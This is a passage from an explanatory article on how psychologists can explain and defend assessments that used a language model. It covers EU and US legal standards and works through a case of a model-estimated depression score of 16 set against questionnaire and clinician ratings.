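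The company should explain to the person the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. In the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union also treated it as useful to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The court said in its own summary that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

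A clinic could explain the effect of different data by running the model again without the remark about sleep and telling the patient that her score falls from 16 to 13. This would help her challenge the decision, since she could point out that the remark was about her baby.

Explaining the principles "actually applied" is harder. A credit-scoring company can normally look up which factors its formula uses, but nobody at the company that made a language model could list the principles by which it turned an interview into a score of 16. The clinic could ask the model for its reasons, but these often leave out things that changed the answer, so the clinic couldn't honestly present them as the principles the model applied. The Austrian case was not about a language model, so it remains open whether a court would accept a set of altered transcripts as a sufficient explanation.

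The ruling also deals with trade secrets. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22*, the solution is to explain the procedure and principles without disclosing the algorithm, and to hold closed proceedings if trade secrets still prevent an explanation. This can overcome a company's secrecy, but a judge who examined the model's parameters in private would understand the 16 no better than the clinic does.

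### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a second right, to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision about a person and of the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply where another EU law already gives her the same right.

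Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person played a real part. But it applies only to certain high-risk uses, which the Act lists in an annex. Several of them could involve psychological assessment:

- choosing job applicants, or deciding on promotion and dismissal
- admitting students or evaluating what they have learned
- deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services, including healthcare
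- setting prices and assessing risk in life and health insurance
- estimating, for the police, how likely someone is to commit a crime.

Ordinary treatment isn't on the list, so if a private clinic uses the 16 to help plan a patient's therapy, Article 86 probably gives her no right to an explanation. Software sold to diagnose depression may count as high-risk because it is a medical device, but Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk for that reason. She would have a much stronger claim to an explanation if an employer rejected her for a job because of the 16.

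Employers and public bodies would find Article 86 easier to comply with than the demand for principles "actually applied". An employer could explain that a language model estimated the applicant's depression from an interview, that a psychologist reviewed the estimate, and that the employer gave it more weight than her references. This explanation describes the model's role in the decision but not what happened inside the model.

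In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses on the list, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on whether the Act classifies a system as high-risk, so a rejected applicant may have difficulty relying on it before December 2027.

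### What an American court wants to know

A psychologist who testifies about the 16 as an expert in an American federal court has to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side that calls her must show it is more likely than not that her testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that she has applied reliably to the case.

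The Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993 lists questions that a judge can ask about a method's reliability. For the depression score, they would look like this:

- Has anyone tested the method? Researchers could compare the model's estimates with questionnaire totals.
- Have other experts reviewed it? A published study would have to cover this model and this prompt.
- What is its error rate? The psychologist would need to know how far the estimates are off, and how often they put people in the wrong severity band.
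- Do standards control how people use it? A fixed model version and fixed instructions would help.
- Do experts in the field generally accept it?

A psychologist with strong validity evidence could answer most of these questions, because none of them is about what happens inside the model. General acceptance would be the hardest to show. In the National Register's survey of American psychologists, only 20% said they trusted AI. Some states still follow the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which makes acceptance by the relevant experts decisive.

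The model's opacity would hurt her most under Rule 702's last requirement. The opposing lawyer could ask how she knows that the model took the baby into account for this patient. A study of other patients wouldn't show this. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge doesn't have to admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. An expert who could add only the model's output would be in an even weaker position. She would do better if she had tested the model on the transcript with and without the baby.

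### A secret risk score at sentencing

The best-known American case about an unexplained score is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial system that Cynthia Rudin compared with three simple rules. The scores put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores was unfair because the company kept its formula secret, so he couldn't test whether they were accurate.

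He lost. The court noted that he could check the information that went into the scores, much of which came from his own answers and public records. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not as the deciding factor, and not to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports with COMPAS scores to warn that the formula is secret, that the scores are based on groups and not on individuals, that no study had validated them for Wisconsin, and that there is concern they might treat minority defendants unfairly.

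*Loomis* suggests that a court may accept a score that nobody in the courtroom can explain, as long as the score plays a limited part and comes with warnings. But the case is only a partial guide for psychologists, because it binds only Wisconsin's courts and was about sentencing, where the ordinary rules of evidence mostly don't apply. Being able to check the inputs also helps a patient less than it helped Loomis. The patient can confirm that the transcript is accurate, but she can't tell which of its thousands of words the model treated as evidence of depression.

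### The unfinished rule on AI evidence

A party might present a model's output without an expert. In a dispute over a dismissal, for example, an employer might have an office manager print out the model's output of 16 and testify that she ran the model. It isn't clear that Rule 702 would apply to her, because she offers no expert opinion. A federal advisory committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by holding such evidence to the same standards as expert testimony.

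The rule is still a proposal. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed, and that the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

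In May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend the rule yet. It revised the text and planned to study it further at its next meeting, according to its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

Commenters disagreed over much the same question that divides the professional texts. Some wanted an expert to vouch for AI evidence in every case, while others thought unbiased validation tests could show it to be reliable without one. The revised text is closer to the first view. It would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert to "explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", but would let the judge rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances.

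Whether an expert could give this testimony about a language model would depend largely on how judges read "explain how". A qualified psychologist could give it if it's enough to describe how the model works in general, how researchers tested it and how often it was wrong, but nobody could if the expert has to describe the computation that led to the 16. The committee's note lists "lack of interpretability" among the problems that can make AI evidence unreliable, so an opposing lawyer would have some support for the stricter reading.

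The delay changes little for a psychologist who testifies about the 16 herself. Furman points out that Rule 702 already applies when an expert witness uses AI to reach her conclusion.

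## How can a psychologist defend an assessment that used a language model?

How much a psychologist has to defend depends on what she asked the model to do. She may have used it

- to word a report whose conclusions she had already reached
- to score material by the rules of a published manual
- to draw a new conclusion about the patient, such as the score of 16.

A psychologist can check the model's wording against her own notes, and a second person can check a score by applying the manual's rules. If the model's output contains a new conclusion, she needs validity evidence to defend it, and that evidence may not exist.

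### Wording a report

Most psychologists who write reports with AI seem to give it limited tasks. Of the 45 school psychologists in Farmer's survey who used AI for reports, 69% had it rewrite sections for clarity and none had it produce a whole report. They reported saving 6.3 hours a week on average, about twice as much as colleagues who used AI for other work.

The psychologist can defend this use without knowing anything about the model's internals. Suppose her notes record low mood on most days for two weeks, and the model writes "persistent low mood", which another clinician might take to mean years. She can notice the change and restore "for the past two weeks" without finding out why the model used "persistent".

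A psychologist can ask a model for more than help with wording without noticing. In the same survey, 67% had AI generate recommendations. A recommendation such as "Refer for an attention assessment" is a new claim about the client unless the psychologist had already decided on it. If she compares the draft with her notes line by line, she will find nothing in the notes that matches the new claim.

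### Scoring by a manual

If a model gives the Rorschach code Morbid Content to "a butterfly with a broken wing", a second scorer can read the response, find the broken wing and agree.

Pimentel and Meyer (2026) used such checks to improve their prompt in *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment*, the study of this code described earlier. With an early version, the model coded any fire or explosion as morbid, even if the person had described nothing as damaged, so they added an instruction that required a damaged object. They also had the model point to the words behind each decision. They accept that this doesn't show how the model reached its decisions, but it makes them easier to inspect. The stated reason may not be the real one, but a second scorer only needs to check whether the person described something as damaged, such as a broken wing.

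The rules can also support the model's scoring over the human's. The original assessor coded "Colors" as a response, but the model did not score it, and Pimentel and Meyer agreed that it was not a genuine response.

A manual makes errors easier to find, but they can still be common. Kleiman, Rader and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT-4o score how well 28 people, half of them with mild cognitive impairment, remembered a story. The model's scores correlated with human scores at about 0.65, so they shared only about 43% of their variance. A clinic with results like these would still need a person to do the scoring.

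Whoever checks the model's codes has to know the scoring manual. The American Board of Professional Psychology's *From Data to Depth* suggests that AI could bring story-based personality tests into ordinary practices, partly because psychologists would need less training in scoring them. It reports early research in which ChatGPT-4o seemed to code rating scales as accurately as people. But a psychologist who never learned to code the stories can't check the model's codes, so she would need a colleague who can.

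### Drawing a new conclusion

A second psychologist might read the interview transcript and estimate a score of 11 where the model estimated 16. The two psychologists have no rule for deciding which score is right, because no manual lists the phrases that add up to a given score. They need evidence from outside the interview, such as a questionnaire the patient completed, and they need to know how accurately the model has scored many other patients.

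Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence, which in this case would look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw data | The interview transcript |
| Candidate indicators | A list of symptoms that the model found in it |
| Algorithmic score | The 16 |
| Validated measure | An estimate with enough evidence for this use and these patients |

Researchers would have to do much more than run the model twice to get from the 16 to a validated measure. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues want explicit scoring rules and a comparison with experts, with neither side seeing the other's results. They also want tests with repeated runs and altered prompts, an error analysis, separate results for different groups, and a procedure for overriding the model.

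### Elena's fifteen-page report

*Ethical Considerations for AI in Psychological Assessment Practice and Training* (2026) describes two invented cases. In one, a clinical psychologist, Dr. Mas, tests Elena, a 28-year-old woman with productivity problems at work, and enters the results into a program. The program writes a 15-page report that mentions "significant pathology" and "impaired cognitive functioning". Elena's verbal and perceptual reasoning are above average, while her working memory and processing speed are slightly below. Dr. Mas notices that the report exaggerates Elena's problems, but Elena's performance review is coming up soon, so Dr. Mas changes a few sections and keeps most of the text.

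Dr. Mas could have checked "impaired cognitive functioning" against the test scores. Two results slightly below average don't amount to impairment, so the phrase must be removed, whatever led the program to write it. "Significant pathology" is harder to check because it doesn't correspond to any one score, so Dr. Mas would have to support it from the interview and Elena's history or delete it.

In the paper's proposed solution, Dr. Mas reviews the whole report, takes Elena's circumstances into account and keeps using the program for first drafts, with patients' consent. The extra review takes time, but Dr. Mas still spends less time on paperwork overall. Because the case is invented, that saving is an assumption.

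### Should psychologists refuse to let a model draw conclusions?

Texas State University's *SPSY Policy on Use of AI* bars school psychology students from using AI to write, revise or summarise psychological reports, even just to help with wording. They also can't use it to generate diagnostic impressions, except in structured exercises without real client data. They can ask it for general ideas, such as ways to improve reading fluency, if they leave out case details.

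Much of that policy is about confidentiality, which is a separate problem from opacity. A clinic that runs a model on its own computer can keep the transcript private and still be unable to explain the 16. Many of the 199 American school psychologists surveyed in *How are school psychologists using artificial intelligence in 2024?* (2026) hesitated to use AI because of concerns about privacy and bias.

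The main reason for a psychologist to refuse to use a language model in an assessment is that the evidence needed to defend it is usually missing. Reviewers also tend to accept wrong scores, and a patient can't easily dispute a score when nobody knows the reasons for it. Often the psychologist can get the same information more simply by asking the patient.

Psychologists may also lose skills, or never acquire them. *Smart Tools, Wise Practice*, a paper on ethics for school psychologists, raises this concern. The other invented case in *Ethical Considerations for AI in Psychological Assessment Practice and Training* shows how it could happen. Jordan, a first-year doctoral student, practises on a virtual 12-year-old. A program suggests attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and possibly a learning disorder, and Jordan copies large parts of its polished text into the report. Jordan has not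 yet learned to form the independent opinion needed to review the program's work. The supervisor keeps the program for practice but discusses its feedback with Jordan and reviews everything that counts towards a grade.

Clinicians' own judgement is also hard to explain, and formulas have often been more accurate. A permanent ban would exclude a model even if good studies supported it. Some patients can't fill in a questionnaire, and a model might point out a remark that the psychologist overlooked. But these arguments for using a model don't require anyone to rely on an untested score now. A clinic could collect the model's scores for a study without showing them to the clinicians treating the patients.

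In the American Board of Professional Psychology's *Ethical Considerations in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice*, two psychologists ask, "What do we do if we cannot verify a point and conclusion made?" They don't answer directly. A reasonable answer is to keep the point out of the conclusion until something else supports it. The psychologist could then use an untested score as a reason to look at the interview again, but not to make a diagnosis. This is a judgement about risk, and a clinic would also have good grounds to refuse such scores altogether.

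### Eight steps for the score of 16

Suppose the clinic runs an open model on its own computer and the patient with the newborn baby is about to be assessed. The psychologist could follow these steps, although none of the studies they are based on tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Decide whether she needs the model | Judgement |
| Look for validation in similar patients | Evidence that accuracy varies between models, tasks and groups |
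| Fix and record the version and prompt | Evidence that both can change scores |
| Obtain consent | Ethics and law |
| Score the interview herself first | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Repeat the model's scoring | Evidence that answers vary between runs |
| Compare the questionnaire, interview and history | Judgement, in line with ordinary practice |
| Resolve conflicts | Judgement |

### Before the interview

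The patient can answer the nine questions of the PHQ-9 in a few minutes, so the psychologist doesn't need a model to get a score. The New Zealand Psychologists Board passes on advice from the country's privacy commissioner, who expects organisations to ask whether a generative AI tool is necessary and whether they could take a different approach. In most cases the psychologist should use only the questionnaire. But the referring doctor has written that this patient plays down her problems on forms. The psychologist decides to use the questionnaire and also have the model read the interview, in case she misses something.

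She then looks for evidence that fits both the population and the purpose, as Clinton and colleagues expect. Lee, Han and Woo's study of interviews is only a partial match, because they calculated the scores with a regression and this clinic asks the model for them directly. The clinic has also tested its model on 100 earlier interviews with known questionnaire totals, and the estimates were off by three points on average. However, only four of those patients had a newborn. If the model badly misjudged a quarter of all such patients, there would still be a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that it misjudged none of these four. The psychologist therefore decides in advance that she may use the estimate to raise questions but not to support a conclusion.

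Next she sets up the record. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues list what researchers should report about a model, and most of the list also suits a patient's file:

| What to record | In this case |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and provider, with a saved copy of the model |
| Use | Date of each run and all settings, including the random draw |
| Instructions | The full prompt and anything the software adds to it |
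| Input | The exact transcript, without names or the doctor's letter |
| Output | Every answer, including those she doesn't use |
| Human changes | Corrections to the transcript, edits to the model's text and the reviewer's name |

A clinic that uses a commercial service can't save the model and may not see the instructions the company adds. It should record these gaps, which give it more reason to keep every answer.

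The psychologist also commits in writing to using the median of ten runs as the model's score and to checking disagreements against the recording. Otherwise she could pick whichever run suited her.

She next asks for the patient's consent, since she can now say exactly which tool she wants to use. The New Zealand Psychologists Board warns that if a psychologist lists too many risks, the client may not be able to tell which ones matter, so she keeps her explanation short. She tells the patient that a program on the clinic's computer will read the transcript, that it can be wrong, that she will rate the interview herself first, and that the patient can refuse without losing anything. The patient agrees in writing.

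### After the interview

The psychologist rates the nine symptoms from the interview and saves her total of 11 before she opens the model's results. She asked the patient directly about thoughts of suicide, and the patient said she had none.

The model returns 16 in seven of ten runs, 15 in two and 17 in one. With a slightly reworded prompt, the median is 15. The 16 was therefore not a chance result of random sampling, though the model could be making the same mistake every time.

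The psychologist then compares both sets of ratings with the questionnaire that the patient filled in.

| Symptom | Psychologist | Patient | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Low mood | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Poor sleep | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tiredness | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Appetite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feeling like a failure | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Poor concentration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
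| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 16 |

The three totals average 13, but an average would hide the disagreement. Half of the four-point gap between the model's total and the patient's comes from loss of interest, for which the model quoted "I don't see the point". The psychologist plays the recording and finds that the patient was talking about staff meetings her employer still invites her to while she is on leave. Elsewhere in the interview she says she enjoys seeing her friends.

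The psychologist changes the line to "I don't see the point of those staff meetings" and runs the model ten more times. The median falls to 12. When she deletes the line, it falls to 8. She keeps the original score of 16 in the record and treats neither number as a correction, because she could go on editing the transcript until the score matched her own judgment. The extra runs show only that the line strongly influenced the original score.

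If the patient had been talking about her life, the psychologist's own rating would probably have been too low. The psychologist would then have had to raise it and ask the patient about suicide again.

She also checks the score for poor sleep, although all three gave it the maximum. The questionnaire measures how often a problem occurs, not why. The patient says she sleeps until seven when her partner looks after the baby. Without the three points for sleep, her total would be 9, just below the moderate range. The psychologist leaves the total at 12, since those were the patient's answers, and explains the poor sleep in the report.

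The patient had an episode of depression five years ago, which makes another one after a birth more likely, and she may have played down her symptoms, as the doctor warned. So the psychologist decides to see her again in two weeks.

### Two versions of the report paragraph

A careless report might read:

> The AI indicated moderately severe depression (PHQ-9 score 16) with poor sleep and hopelessness. I recommend treatment for depression.

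The psychologist couldn't defend this paragraph. The patient's PHQ-9 score was 12, and the 16 was an estimate from an interview. The "hopelessness" came from a remark about meetings. The phrase "The AI indicated" leaves it unclear whether the psychologist agrees. The only observation the patient could dispute is the one about her sleep.

A version that she can defend is longer:

> Ms A. describes low mood on more than half of the days in the past two weeks, but she still enjoys seeing friends. She scored 12 on the PHQ-9, which is in the moderate range. Three of these points are for poor sleep, and she sleeps well when her partner looks after the baby. She told me she has no thoughts of suicide. She had an episode of depression five years ago. In my opinion she has mild to moderate symptoms of depression, and I will repeat the questionnaire in two weeks. With her written consent, I also had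 a language model (name, version and date) estimate a score from the interview transcript. It gave 16. I did not base my opinion on this estimate because I know of no study that tested the model with new parents, and because a remark about work meetings strongly influenced the result. The clinic has kept the prompt and all the model's answers.

The psychologist had reason to include the second paragraph, even though she didn't rely on the estimate. *Ethical Considerations for AI in Psychological Assessment Practice and Training* summarises guidelines by Dumas and colleagues (2025), who want psychologists to explain in the final report how they used AI. Also, a lawyer who found an undisclosed estimate of 16 in the file could accuse her of hiding it.

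For the other uses, a sentence or two may be enough, as long as what it says is true. If the model helped with wording, the psychologist could write, "I used a language model to make this report easier to read and checked every statement against my notes." If it scored responses by a manual, she could write, "A language model coded the responses by the manual's rules. A trained colleague coded them independently, and we used the same rules to settle the differences."

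### When the client asks why

If the patient asks why the psychologist thinks she has mild to moderate symptoms, the psychologist can go through the questionnaire, what the patient said about her mood and friends, and the earlier episode. This explanation doesn't involve the model. The psychologist can also show the patient the three sets of ratings and ask whether any of them look wrong.

The patient may also ask why the program gave a higher number. The psychologist could reply: "I don't know exactly, and neither do the people who made it. When I clarified that your remark was about meetings, the number dropped by four points, so that remark seems to have mattered. I didn't use the number to reach my conclusion."

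A psychologist can defend the assessment by describing its safeguards. The New Zealand Psychologists Board thinks psychologists should be able to do this, and gives cross-checks between clinicians and AI programs as an example of a safeguard. The psychologist should not ask the model to explain its output and present that explanation to the patient as the real reason for the output.

### When opposing counsel asks how the model works

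Suppose the patient later has a dispute with her employer and the psychologist testifies. The psychologist could say: "The language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. Its developers trained it on a very large amount of text, and nobody can list the rules by which it turns an interview into a score. When our clinic tested it on 100 interviews, its estimates were off by three points on average. I can't tell you which calculations produced the score of 16, and my opinion doesn't depend on them."

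The psychologist should not say that the model looks for symptoms as a clinician would, because she has no evidence that it does. She also has to know what happened to the transcript. The New Zealand Psychologists Board warns that a psychologist facing a complaint can't defend herself by saying she didn't know how a tool used data. In this case, she can answer that the transcript never left the clinic's computer.

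A lawyer might then ask whether the psychologist ignored the model's 16 just because it differed from her own score. The file shows that she saved her 11 first and decided beforehand to settle any differences from the recording, which supports her reading of the remark about meetings. But she should admit that she mostly replayed passages where her scoring and the model's differed, so she could have missed errors they shared. The patient's questionnaire could help catch those errors, but not if the patient played down her symptoms.

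### When a colleague gets another score

A colleague puts the transcript into a newer version of the model and gets 13, which would move the patient from the moderately severe range to the moderate one. They first check that the transcript, prompt and settings are the same. Then they run the saved copy of the old version, which gives a median of 16 again, so the change of version explains the difference. If they had used a commercial service that had withdrawn the old version, they could only have compared the new score with the saved answers.

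Such differences are to be expected. *Establishing the behavioral feasibility of a structured story-generation paradigm for neurophysiological research* had Claude and ChatGPT score the same stories for creativity. Their intraclass correlation was 0.67, so about a third of the variation in scores came from something other than differences between the stories. The researchers concluded that the ratings were "not fully interchangeable across models". The models' combined scores agreed even less with human ratings, at 0.50. The study measured creativity rather than depression, and compared two companies' models rather than two versions of one, but a psychologist still has no reason to assume that her two versions are interchangeable.

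The newer version's estimate of 13 is closer to the patient's total of 12, but one patient's result isn't enough to show that the newer version is better. The clinic would have to run both versions on its 100 earlier interviews and compare the results with the known totals. In the meantime, the psychologist can tell her colleague that she doesn't know why the versions differ. She doesn't have to change the report, because she based her opinion on the questionnaire, the interview and the patient's history.
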